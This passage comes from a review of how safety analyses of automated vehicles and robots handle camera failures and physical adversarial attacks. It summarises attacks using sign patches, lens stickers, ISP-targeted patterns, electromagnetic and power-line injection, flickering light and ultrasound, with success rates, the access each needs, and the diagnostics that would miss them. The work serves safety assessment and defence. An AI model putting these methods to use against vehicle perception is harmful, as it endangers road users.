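### Whether a patch would fool both kinds of channel

The train figures suggest that the conventional channels could be a strong defence against patches. Suppose a saboteur leaves an obstacle on the track with a patch that fools all three neural networks, which is plausible because transfer attacks sometimes work. If the patch doesn't affect the three conventional channels and their errors are independent, all three miss the obstacle with probability 0.04³, or 6.4 in 100,000. A train could then encounter such an obstacle once every 640 hours and still meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

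If the patch instead fools all six channels 30% of the time, a train can encounter one at most once in about three million hours and still meet the target. For a fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night, the limit falls from about 14,000 attacks a year to three. The 30% is only an illustration, but whether the target is realistic clearly depends on how often the patch fools the conventional channels.

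Gleirscher and colleagues did not test a patch on either kind of channel, so only general arguments are available. A patch computed from a network's gradients exploits features that the network learned in training. A conventional program might instead check for a break in the straight lines of the rails, and there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern to fool it. To defeat both, an attacker must fit two effects into one printed area, which probably lowers the success rate of each.

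However, the attacker can also try to cause the second effect deliberately. A black-box search works on hand-written software as well as on networks. Simpler tricks may also work, because both kinds of channel need a visible difference between the obstacle and the track. An object painted in the colours of the track bed, or a sheet printed with a picture of empty rails, reduces that difference for any method that relies on ordinary images. Stereo cameras or radar would be harder to deceive this way because they measure distance.

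A conventional channel therefore probably protects well against patches designed only to fool networks, but much less well against an attacker who knows about the channel. Gleirscher and colleagues also allow a second, differently trained network to replace the conventional channel, which would remove the main reason to expect the two channels to respond differently to a patch. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that designers not assume failures are independent and that they use experiments, where possible, to estimate how correlated the failures are. Such an experiment would be fairly easy for a patch, since testers can run both channels on the same photographs of a patched obstacle.

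### Missed signs on a taxiway

Pai's fault tree, which includes the errors of a learned component, is for an aircraft braking system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing. Its target is much less demanding than the train's. Pai analyzes only the alert that warns the crew near a restricted area, not automatic braking. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

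An earlier assessment of the same system had assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Since an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, the assessment halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component. Pai keeps that figure but corrects the assessment for treating a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing while all the equipment is running and available, as is also the case in most attacks on cameras.

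The system does not rely on a single image. It collects the network's answers for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least 6 contain a detection. If *q* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability that it fails to confirm a sign is

$$P_{\text{missed}}=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,q^{\,i}(1-q)^{12-i}$$

This stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as *q* is below about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Because the confirmation rule compensates for missed images, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough.

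A patch on the sign changes *q*, the chance that the network misses the sign in a single image, for all 12 images. If the patch raises *q* to 0.5, the formula gives a 39% chance that the system misses the sign, and at 0.7 the chance is 88%. The rule protects better against an attack that makes the network detect a fake sign. A fake sign that fools the network in 30% of images gets the required 6 detections about 12% of the time. All three figures assume independent images, which is unrealistic for a pattern that stays in view. Because successive images are correlated, Pai uses the formula only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic image sequences.

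Pai rules out adversarial transformations in pre-processing and also makes three assumptions that show fairly clearly which other attacks the analysis leaves out.

- The camera works normally and faithfully records the scene. This excludes blinding the camera or putting a sticker on its lens.
- The scene contains no other sign or object that could pass for a No Entry sign. This excludes a fake sign beside the taxiway.
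- No transmission errors occur between the camera and the warning system. This excludes manipulated data on the cable.

None of these assumptions excludes a patch on a genuine sign. The camera records the patched sign accurately, the data arrive intact, and pre-processing adds nothing. The fault tree already includes the resulting event, an unconfirmed sign, but not the probability that a patch causes it, because the requirement for *q* refers to signs as they appear in ordinary operation. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent test images to support the requirement, but a representative sample would contain few patched signs, if any.

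Pai does not claim to cover attacks and leaves false detections for later work, but admits that omitting false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The gap is less serious than on the driverless train, because two pilots are looking out of the window and few people can get close to a taxiway sign. A version that brakes without the pilots would probably need a stricter objective and a separate treatment of fake signs.

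### Failures that begin at the lens

Other published analyses concern the camera itself. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci applied FMEA to five components of a car's front camera: the lens, the camera body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the ISP. They list 26 failures, including scratches, condensation, ice, dead pixels, stripes across the image and missing noise reduction. They did not rank the failures by risk, because they found no data to base a ranking on.

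To test the effects of camera failures, researchers programmed 130 versions of them, applied these to street scenes filmed in Karlsruhe, and ran six object detectors on the altered images. They measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms. Lens flare lowered one detector's score from 89% to 57%. When the camera's colour filter failed, most detectors scored below 10%. Five hundred dead pixels lowered the worst-affected detector's score only from 88% to 84%.

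Two of the detectors each use a pair of cameras, and Ceccarelli and Secci disturbed only one camera in each pair. Strong changes in brightness still severely reduced detection, because each detector needs two good images. A second camera used to measure distance is therefore not a spare, and a fault tree should not join such a pair with an AND gate.

They also ran 2,700 simulated drives, about 80 hours, with software that steers by a single camera. The car collided 4 times in 150 drives with clean images, and 6 times with stripes across the image. Black images, heavy blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. But the car completed some drives even with entirely black images, because the road was straight and nothing was in the way, so completing a drive is weak evidence that the camera was working.

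This catalogue lists the effects of several attacks as accidental faults. A strong lamp makes the image too bright, paint on the lens acts like dirt, and flickering light produces stripes. Planning for these faults therefore gives some protection against the attacks. The catalogue does not include an adversarial patch on a road sign, because the patch damages no component.

The measured effects are also a poor guide to attacks. The small loss from dead pixels applies when the pixels fail in no particular pattern, but Ceccarelli and Secci warn that a few altered pixels in well-chosen positions can make a classifier fail. They also left bright lines from laser damage to the sensor out of the experiments because they consider this failure very rare in cars. That is sensible for accidental damage from another car's lidar, but not for deliberate damage by an attacker with a laser. Their study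 covers only accidental failures, and they used research on attacks mainly to check that their list of failures was complete.

In their 2026 conference paper *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari studied a single failure, cracked glass in front of a camera, in more depth. They first filmed traffic past a coin-sized crack in a windscreen. The detector missed a vehicle in one frame and reported one that wasn't there in another. Its confidence in a real car also rose from 0.75 to 0.92, apparently because the crack gave the car a clearer edge.

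The researchers then simulated how stress spreads through glass and generated 10,000 crack patterns. For comparison, they collected 65 photographs of real cracks and expanded them to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping. They laid both sets over existing images and measured detection only for objects behind the cracks. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, for two collections of road scenes, each tested with a different detector.

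| Objects and image collection | Clean images | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, KITTI | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| Trucks, KITTI | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
| Cars, BDD100K | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |
| Trucks, BDD100K | 62.0 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Pedestrians, BDD100K | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |

Most scores fall, but the score for pedestrians in KITTI nearly triples behind photographed cracks. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to the extra edges, as they do for the car in the video. A gain that large may also depend on which pedestrians happened to be behind the cracks. Either way, the effect of a crack depends heavily on its pattern, so an FMEA entry that lists only "cracked glass: reduced detection" is too coarse to support a probability estimate.

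Prabhakar and colleagues call their images "adversarial samples" and refer to black-box attacks, but they explain that the cracks arise naturally and that nobody designed them to exploit a particular model. An analyst looking for evidence about attackers could easily misread the title. The figures are averages over random cracks, so they cover a vandal who hits the camera with a stone but not a sticker with a computed pattern of dots, because the sticker's maker selects the pattern for its effect.

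### Lens tampering in a hazard log

Bloomfield and colleagues included attackers in their analysis of a modified golf cart, a test vehicle for taxi trips on private land. The cart had a stereo camera, a lidar and a neural network for detecting objects. They used a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a system's data flows and asks what happens if each one is missing, late or wrong. They added malicious acts to the possible causes and assumed that attackers had expert knowledge, since anyone can buy a vehicle that is on sale and practise on it.

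The published extract from the team's hazard log covers the flow of images from the camera. It lists the deviation "no image from camera" with two causes, hardware failure and lens tampering. Both lead to the same hazard, an unnecessary emergency stop. The existing protections are a cross-check with the lidar and checks before each test. The team recommended two further diagnostics, for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality.

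This study shows that safety analysts do sometimes consider attackers, and it used no new kind of diagram. It also did not require an estimate of how often someone tampers with a lens, because this kind of study can justify a countermeasure without a probability.

Even so, the entry covers only tampering that removes the image. A few dots on the lens, or a patch on an object ahead, would leave a sharp image with the wrong content, which an image-quality check would probably pass. The lidar could still detect a pedestrian the network missed, but it could not correct a misread sign. Bloomfield and colleagues published only an extract of the log, so other rows may cover misread scenes. They do say that attacks on the learned components are a credible threat if someone can modify those components' inputs or outputs.

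The team's own tests gave them a reason to add such a row. In the laboratory, they made the cart stop by showing it a panel with a printed picture of the back of a car. The network often classified the panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture, even though the camera was working and nobody was trying to deceive it. A single brake command also made the cart stop completely before it could accelerate again, so an appearing attack would have needed to succeed only once. The team proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive brake commands. This would make a false stop harder to cause but would delay braking for a real obstacle.

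## Laboratory experiments on scenes, optics and camera electronics

The golf cart braked for a printed picture of a car, though nobody had designed the picture to cause this error. In the laboratory, researchers try to cause such errors deliberately and count how often they succeed. They have attacked most stages of the imaging chain, from the road sign to the cable behind the sensor. Kühr and colleagues criticise much of this work for using unrealistic hardware, such as smartphones and semi-professional cameras.

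The success rates measure only how often the recognition software gave wrong answers. A separate test is needed to determine whether the camera's own diagnostics would have raised an alarm.

### Altered signs and false signs

In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and had a neural network classify pictures of it. The network labeled the sign "speed limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. This showed that a printed pattern can keep working as distance and angle change. But the researchers had full access to the network, and it was a classifier that only had to name the sign in a picture, whereas the software in a car must also find the sign in a street scene.

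Attackers also have to put stickers on the face of a sign in advance, and every driver can see that something covers the lettering until someone removes them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, therefore moved the pattern to the rim of the sign. Their software traces the sign's edge, and a second network then generates a pattern for this narrow band. The second network's training penalises visible differences from the sign in colour, texture and fine detail.

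Ji and colleagues attacked four sign classifiers with full access to each, and their highest success rate was 90%. Printed copies of the attack patterns still worked at several distances and viewing angles, and some patterns also fooled networks that had not been used to design them.

The main advance over the older stickers is concealment. Drivers who can still read the speed limit have little reason to report the sign, so it may stay up longer and more cars will pass it. In the two-channel car example, this raises *a*, the share of encounters with an attacker present, even if *s*, the success rate, stays the same.

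*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for appearing attacks. It uses a text-to-image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that networks classify as a particular traffic sign. The attacker does not have to touch a real sign, because the picture can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

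Some earlier methods produced noisy patterns that looked suspicious and worked only on the network they had been computed for. Others used image generators, which often left the word "STOP" or a number in the picture. In a user study, 68% of participants recognised images from one such method as traffic signs. Such an image is a forged sign, and a camera that detects it as a sign is classifying it much as people do. Ma and colleagues therefore remove sign-like text and concentrate the search on the main object in the picture.

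Across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign, their printed images succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. They report that this is 3.6 and 4.9 times the rates of two earlier attacks, which implies rates of about 23% and 17%. In a driving simulation, their images always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while the earlier attacks never did. They designed the images with full access to one network and transferred them to others, including the systems in two commercially available cars.

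The method depends on the image generator's training data. In one comparison, the success rate was 82.2% for stop signs but 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which were rare in that data. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by letting the attacker supply a reference picture for the generator to imitate.

No camera diagnostic can be expected to detect these sign attacks, because the camera delivers an accurate picture of what is in front of it. Detecting them requires information from another source, such as a map that shows no stop sign at that spot. Kühr and colleagues found no paper devoted to defences in the physical world. They suggest that researchers look into combining camera images with map data and digital signals from the road.

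### Lenses and image signal processors

A sticker on the lens is too close to be in focus, so each printed dot appears as a soft blot in the image. This rules out the fine patterns that most digital attacks use. *Adversarial camera stickers* therefore describes a method that determines which blots the camera can physically record while searching for an arrangement that causes errors. With one such sticker in place, a classifier mistook a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints and at most sizes. The attacker needs access to the camera only once. A check for dirt on the lens might detect the dots, since they blur the image in a similar way.

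The lens and the ISP also change patterns that an attacker has placed elsewhere. An ISP can erase a fine pattern by averaging neighbouring pixels to reduce noise, or strengthen it by sharpening edges. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, used these effects to deceive a classifier when it received images from one camera but not from another.

Let *A* and *B* be the two cameras, each turning a scene *x* into a finished image, and let *f* be the classifier. The attacker wants *f* to give the false label *t* for images from camera *A* and to keep its original answer *y*<sub>B</sub> for images from camera *B*. The search minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

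$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(A(x+\delta)),\,t\big)+\lambda\, L\big(f(B(x+\delta)),\,y_B\big)$$

The first term rewards a change δ that deceives camera *A*. The second penalises any effect on camera *B*, and λ sets the balance between them. This search needs gradients, which a hardware ISP does not provide, so Phan and colleagues approximated each ISP with a differentiable model and used that model's gradients.

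The first of the paper's two main experiments altered the raw sensor data before it reached the image signal processor (ISP). It tested two hardware ISPs, which the paper describes as state-of-the-art automotive designs, and two simple software ones. The attack deceived the classifier that received the targeted ISP's output 92% of the time. A real attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP, which is much harder to get than access to a road sign.

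The second experiment targeted the lens. A camera on a tripod photographed altered pictures on a monitor, which let the researchers collect thousands of test images. They compared a commercial lens with a three-element plastic lens they had made, using the same type of ISP with both. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against the lens it had been designed for. The attacker needed a good model of the camera but no access to the inside of it.

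Phan and colleagues computed one attack as if the camera passed the pattern on unchanged, and it succeeded 0.1% of the time. Including the lens and ISP in the search raised the success rate to as much as 95%, with the same limit on the size of the change.

A test result for one camera may not hold for another, even if both use the same recognition network. If a manufacturer changes the lens supplier or updates the image signal processor, results from the old camera are a poor guide to attacks on the new one. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have tuned it to a different camera.

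Fitting two different cameras gives some protection against a pattern designed for only one of them. But an attacker who knows both could change the second term in the formula to reward deceiving camera *B* as well. The 92% and 90% figures do not measure the chance that two different cameras fail together, because Phan and colleagues searched for patterns that deceive only one.

The contrast between 0.1% and 95% probably exaggerates the effect for road signs, because it comes from faint changes to pictures of everyday objects. The large, bold shapes on a stop sign lose less detail in a lens or an ISP. Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs in their search, so their stickers had already been adapted to at least one camera.

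Kühr and colleagues describe another attack on image processing, which exploits the step that shrinks an image for the network. The attacker hides a second picture in the original, and the hidden picture appears only after the image is shrunk. In two of the papers they reviewed, the attacker must already have access to the software that handles the images. They also cite work showing that processing the same raw image with several ISPs can weaken adversarial changes. That fits the findings of Phan and colleagues, because a pattern that works with one ISP may not work with another.

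### Radio interference on the camera cable

The cable between the image sensor and the processor can act as an antenna. In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) explain how an attacker with a transmitter can use this to distort images without touching the camera. The interference adds to the voltage on the cable, so the receiver reads some zeros as ones. Each row of the image travels as one packet of data. The receiver discards a corrupted packet and puts the next row in its place.

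The missing row makes the ISP assign the wrong colours to the rows below it. In a Bayer mosaic, rows of green and red filters alternate with rows of blue and green ones, so once a row is missing, the ISP treats blue readings as green and green readings as red. This continues down the image until another missing row restores the correct sequence. The band between the two missing rows usually looks purple.

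The bands would probably look different with the clear filters common in car cameras. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that took the colour filters into account.

Real attack images take a lot of equipment to produce, so Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated the coloured bands in software. They first compared the simulation with 300 images from a real attack by measuring how much accuracy a dozen object detectors lost on each set. The difference was not statistically significant, which supports the simulation, but with so few detectors the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

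They then added bands to road scenes from a collection of 10,000 and tested three networks that detect objects in traffic and mark the drivable part of the road. Without an attack, average precision for objects was 74% to 84%, depending on the network and the conditions. It fell to 58% to 76% with up to six bands, and to 21% to 38% with 13 or more. The attack had the greatest effect on motorway scenes.

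The networks were much better at finding the road itself. The overlap between the area they marked and the true drivable area fell only from 87–93% to 76–81% in the most severe attacks. A car under attack could therefore still locate the road fairly well while missing most of the vehicles on it, and a diagnostic that only checks whether the road is visible might not detect the attack.

In principle, the receiver could easily detect this attack by counting the corrupted packets it has to discard. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to change the transmission protocol to notify the system of disrupted packets, which suggests that the ordinary protocol gives no useful warning. They also point out that shielding reduces the interference but adds weight, and that cable openings make the shielding less effective.

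Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found a different effect. Their signal covered the image with translucent red, green and blue bands, and no packets were lost. They pointed the camera module of a small, inexpensive computer at street scenes on a screen and placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable.

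The experiment compared six object detectors on 93 scenes with and without the attack. The share of real objects found fell by 16 to 21 percentage points in four small versions of YOLO, by 4 points in DETR and by less than 1 point in Faster R-CNN. The experiment does not show whether the attack would work from further away or on a camera in a car, where the housing and cable may be better shielded.

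Zhang, Wang and colleagues claim that such an attack does not trigger conventional digital integrity checks. They are probably right, because a checksum shows whether the processor received the same numbers that the sensor sent. If the interference changes the pixel values before the sensor turns them into numbers, the checksum is calculated from false values and still matches.

However, the researchers did not test any diagnostics. They observed no packet loss, and from the appearance of the bands they consider it highly likely that the signal acts on the pixels directly, though they leave the exact cause to future work. The claim is plausible for checksums on the data link, but the evidence does not cover other kinds of self-test. For example, a sensor with reference pixels, whose correct values are known in advance, might still reveal the interference.

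Both experiments used CMOS sensors. In older work on CCD sensors, another type of image chip, attackers could influence individual pixels and insert patterns of their choice. CMOS sensors are cheaper and more common, and are generally harder to manipulate this precisely.

### Interference through the power supply

*CamPI* (2026), a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes an attack that sends a signal into the camera's power supply and leaves no visible trace in the scene. According to PaperNotes' *CamPI* (2026), an online summary of the paper, the signal disturbs the circuits that read out the sensor. The camera samples this fast signal too slowly to record it correctly, so the signal appears as a slower wave, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Because the camera reads its pixels in a fixed order, the wave shows up as stripes. The attacker can shape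 the stripes by varying the signal.

In simulations on seven image classifiers, with the attacker given full access to each, the attack changed the label in 96.8% of cases on average and in 90.6% for the most resistant classifier. Any change of label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong label.

The researchers also produced stripes in six commercial cameras, four with CMOS sensors and two with CCD sensors. The effect is therefore not limited to one design. But they recorded different signal settings for each camera, even for two with the same model number, so an attacker would probably have to adjust the signal for each one.

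According to PaperNotes, physical attacks on one security camera, tested with 100 images, succeeded 92% of the time with full access to the classifier and 82% without it. The attacker needs physical access to the power line and must keep the signal in step with the camera's readout. According to the summary, the evaluation covered only classification, not object detection.

An attacker with access to the power line could cut it, but a dead feed is easy to notice. The stripe attack leaves the camera running and sending images, so a check for a missing feed would not detect it. The supplement to *CamPI* shows the disturbed images and suggests filtering the power supply, but it does not report whether any of the six cameras registered a fault. A supply-voltage monitor might detect the signal if it measures quickly enough.

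### Flickering light and sound

Attacks with flickering light exploit the rolling shutter. If a lamp flickers too fast for the human eye to notice, the camera exposes some rows of the image while the lamp is bright and others while it is dark. The camera therefore records stripes on an object that looks evenly lit to a person.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) chose a light's flicker so that the stripes it produced in the camera image would make a classifier give a particular wrong label. This worked up to 84% of the time. The attacker must control a light shining on the object, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the object or the camera.

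A moving car makes this harder because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and the stripes can land in a different place in each frame. An error that appears and disappears is less likely to get past a tracker. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that addresses this by adjusting the timing of the light to the camera's operation and the car's movement. The attacker therefore needs information about both, which a sticker does not require once it is in place.

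Ordinary LED lamps also flicker, and many automotive sensors have functions to reduce the effect. Kühr and colleagues list these functions among the image-quality improvements that could help against attacks. But the manufacturers' methods are often proprietary, and a function designed for ordinary lamps may not work against flicker designed to evade it. Another proposed defence is to read out the sensor's rows in random order, so that the attacker cannot predict where the stripes will fall.

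An attacker can use sound to disrupt image stabilisation, in which a camera measures its own motion and shifts the image to compensate. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Phantom Menace* that ultrasound can make the motion sensor vibrate at its natural frequency, so that it registers movement when the camera is still. The software then corrects for this false movement and blurs a sharp image. A camera without stabilisation is not exposed to this attack, though sound can still disturb a movable lens.

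During the ultrasound attack, the motion sensor still delivers readings and the software processes them as intended, so a test for a dead component would pass. Comparing the readings with the vehicle's speed and steering data might reveal the false movement. A sharpness test could detect the blur, but it would have to tolerate the blur of normal night driving.

Lu and colleagues tested robots against this and five other camera attacks, including lasers, projected images and electromagnetic interference. They measured whether the robot completed its task, which is closer to system-level success than the error rate for single images. They simulated the attacks at three strengths on four models that turn images and instructions into movements, then attacked a real robot arm that moved blocks. They assumed that attackers knew nothing about the model or the type of sensor. All the models were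 vulnerable, but the effect varied with the task, the attack and the model's design.

### How feasible the attacks are

The attacks differ greatly in the equipment and knowledge they require. Kühr and colleagues rated the attacks in 38 papers using the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434. They gave each attack an impact *I* and a feasibility *F*, both from 1 to 4. Impact includes the effect on safety and on the operation of the vehicle, and whether the attacker can choose the result. Feasibility depends on knowledge of the system, equipment, expertise and the distance from which the attack works. They combined the two into a risk level from 1 to 5:

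$$R=\max\left(\operatorname{round}\left(5\cdot\frac{I\cdot F}{16}\right),\,1\right)$$

(In their paper the rounding comes before the multiplication by five, but that would allow only the levels 1 and 5, and their ratings use all five.)

Of the 38 attacks, 13 are rated high risk (4 or 5), 12 medium (3) and 13 low. The best-known kind places printed images, stickers or other objects in the scene. The attacks in four of the six papers on this kind are rated low risk and those in the other two medium, mostly because they required detailed knowledge of the target or special equipment. All five high-risk attacks on the scene used light or projected images, and none required knowledge of the system.

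Rolling-shutter attacks rank higher, and four of the seven are rated high risk. Both papers on acoustic attacks are rated low, partly because the attacks worked only within 10 centimetres.

These ratings are useful for comparing attacks, but an analyst should not treat them as probabilities. An attack with the highest impact and the lowest feasibility gets a risk level of 1, because 5 × 4/16 is 1.25. If someone later publishes a tool that raises its feasibility to 3, the level rises to 4 although the camera has not changed. The ratings also predate DiffSign, whose images transferred to networks its designers had no access to. That removes one of the main reasons printed attacks were rated low.

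### Evidence that laboratory results overstate the threat

Some researchers have tried to reproduce laboratory attacks in harder conditions and failed. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patches in the Californian desert. A drone, mostly at a height of 120 metres, filmed a Jeep driving around a property. The researchers fixed patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along the route. The largest patches were 1.2 metres square. The 22 videos included glare, dust and trees that partly hid the car.

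The researchers used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the others had additional training on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. The attack worked well when the researchers inserted the patches digitally. For the version trained on drone images, average precision fell from 71% to 14% with a small patch and to 2% with a larger one. Random patterns of the same sizes caused no loss, so the drop came from the computed pattern and not the area it covered. The detector still found most of the vehicles, but it also reported many that did not exist.

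Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in the desert in which a printed patch worked as intended. They ruled out some simple explanations, because the same printed patches caused false detections in close-up photographs and a patch inserted digitally into a desert image also worked.

They suspect the main reason was size. A patch computed for the satellite images was 160 pixels on each side, which at 30 centimetres per pixel is 48 metres on the ground, about 40 times the width of the largest print. The drone flew much lower than a satellite, which makes up for part of the difference. But in a digital test, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

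This is strong evidence that a patch can be useless outside the conditions it was computed for, but weaker evidence about patches in general. Hartnett and colleagues tried only one type of attack and, with one exception, left out the standard averaging over random changes in the image. The exception included sizes from half to double the original and did no better, but that range may have been too narrow. Two of the four detectors also performed very poorly on overhead images even without a patch.

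Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks "do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems". The trial supports this for the overhead images they studied, but not for road signs, which are larger in the image and are approached by cars along a predictable path. They also argue that adversarial patches matter only if they work at least as well as simpler methods, such as camouflage or a bag over a stop sign. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an attacker would use a patch, but a safety analyst has to consider the simpler methods as well.

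Speed is another obstacle, at least for attacks that compute a new change for every image. Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, altered the camera images of a simulated car. One of their two attacks needed full knowledge of the network, and the other needed only its outputs. Both caused collisions in more than 60% of city drives and more than 95% of motorway drives, compared with 12% and 3% without an attack.

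However, even the most efficient attacks would have to run at least 60 times faster to keep up with a real car, which has to process each image and react in less than 50 milliseconds. A 60-fold gap means the calculation takes about three seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 40 metres. The simulator could wait for the calculation, so the collision rates apply only to attacks faster than any that exist yet. The attacker would also need a way to change the images inside the vehicle, for instance over its internal network.

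This objection does not apply to stickers, printed signs, lens patterns or a fixed change that works on many images, because the attacker can take as long as necessary to compute them in advance. Faster hardware could also close part of the gap, so the 60-fold figure applies only to the two attacks measured and is not a lasting limit.

The table compares the main experiments, but their percentages are not directly comparable. Some count any wrong answer, others count only one chosen wrong answer, and others measure a detector's accuracy.

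| Attack | Point of entry | Access needed | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Scene | Contact with the sign, full knowledge of the network | Real sign, one classifier | Chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of frames from a moving car |
| Pattern on the rim of a sign (Ji and colleagues) | Scene | Contact with the sign, full knowledge or transfer | Four classifiers, some printed signs | Up to 90% success |
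| Picture misread as a sign (Ma and colleagues) | Scene | A visible place near the road, full knowledge or transfer | Printed images in varied conditions | 83.3% success on average |
| Dotted sticker (*Adversarial camera stickers*) | Lens | Contact with the camera | Classifier, everyday objects | Keyboard read as a mouse from most viewpoints |
| Pattern for one lens (Phan and colleagues) | Scene | A model of the camera and classifier | Pictures on a monitor | 90% success |
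| Pattern for one ISP (Phan and colleagues) | Raw sensor data | Access between sensor and ISP | Two hardware and two software ISPs | 92% success |
| Coloured bands from lost rows (Liao and colleagues) | Data cable | Transmitter near the camera | Simulated bands on road images | Average precision down from 74–84% to 21–38% in severe attacks |
| Rainbow bands (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Sensor electronics | Antenna 5 cm from the cable | Inexpensive camera module, 93 scenes | 1 to 21 percentage points fewer objects found |
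| Stripes through the power supply (*CamPI*) | Power supply | Contact with the power line | Seven classifiers in simulation, one camera in physical tests | 96.8% in simulation; 82% to 92% in physical tests, according to PaperNotes |
| Flickering light (Sayles and colleagues) | Rolling shutter | Control of a lamp that lights the object | Image classifier | Up to 84% success with a chosen wrong label |
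| Ultrasound and five other camera attacks (Lu and colleagues) | Optics and electronics | Signal source near the camera, no knowledge of the model | Four robot models in simulation, one real robot arm | Robots failed tasks; effect varied with model and task |
| Printed patches seen from above (Hartnett and colleagues) | Scene | Contact with the vehicle or ground, full knowledge or transfer | Drone videos in a desert | No frame in which a patch worked |
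| New change for every image (Huang and colleagues) | Image data | Access to images inside the car | Driving simulator | Collisions in over 60% of city and 95% of motorway drives, but at least 60 times too slow for real use |

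## Tests on commercial products

In most laboratory experiments, the researchers knew the network they were attacking. Manufacturers rarely publish the networks in their products, so a product test shows whether an attack works without that knowledge. The test also includes the tracking, memory and control software around the network, so it comes closer to measuring system-level success.

Tests on commercial products are expensive and usually cover few products. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, only two earlier studies of printed patches and posters on road signs had included a commercial car. Each tested a single vehicle model, unnamed in one of the studies, and tried each attack only once.

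### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep the cars partly anonymous, as agreed with the manufacturers, they call them C1 to C4 and list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which is an untested decoy. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

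Wang, Xie and colleagues selected three hiding attacks that had already worked on networks other than the ones they were designed on. RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues (2018), extends their stop-sign stickers to object detectors. SIB comes from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and FTE from Jia and colleagues (2022). None of these groups had published their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the original target networks, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

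The researchers computed each attack on two substitute networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairs, three attacks and two substitutes, running each combination three times. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign.

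The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other networks.

The two successful attacks, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, were both against C2's stop-sign recognition. Of the three attacks, RP2 had transferred to other academic networks least often, at 18.9%, and FTE most often, at 89.8%. FTE's inventors had also reported success on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. Success on other academic networks was a poor predictor of success on these products.

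The same methods failed against C2's recognition of speed limit signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different types of sign. C2's stop-sign recognition was easier to fool than academic networks, and they suggest this is because the manufacturer needed to limit false alarms or because long development cycles delay newer network designs. They could not check these explanations because the product is closed. They reported the results to all four manufacturers, but the paper does not mention any resulting change to C2.

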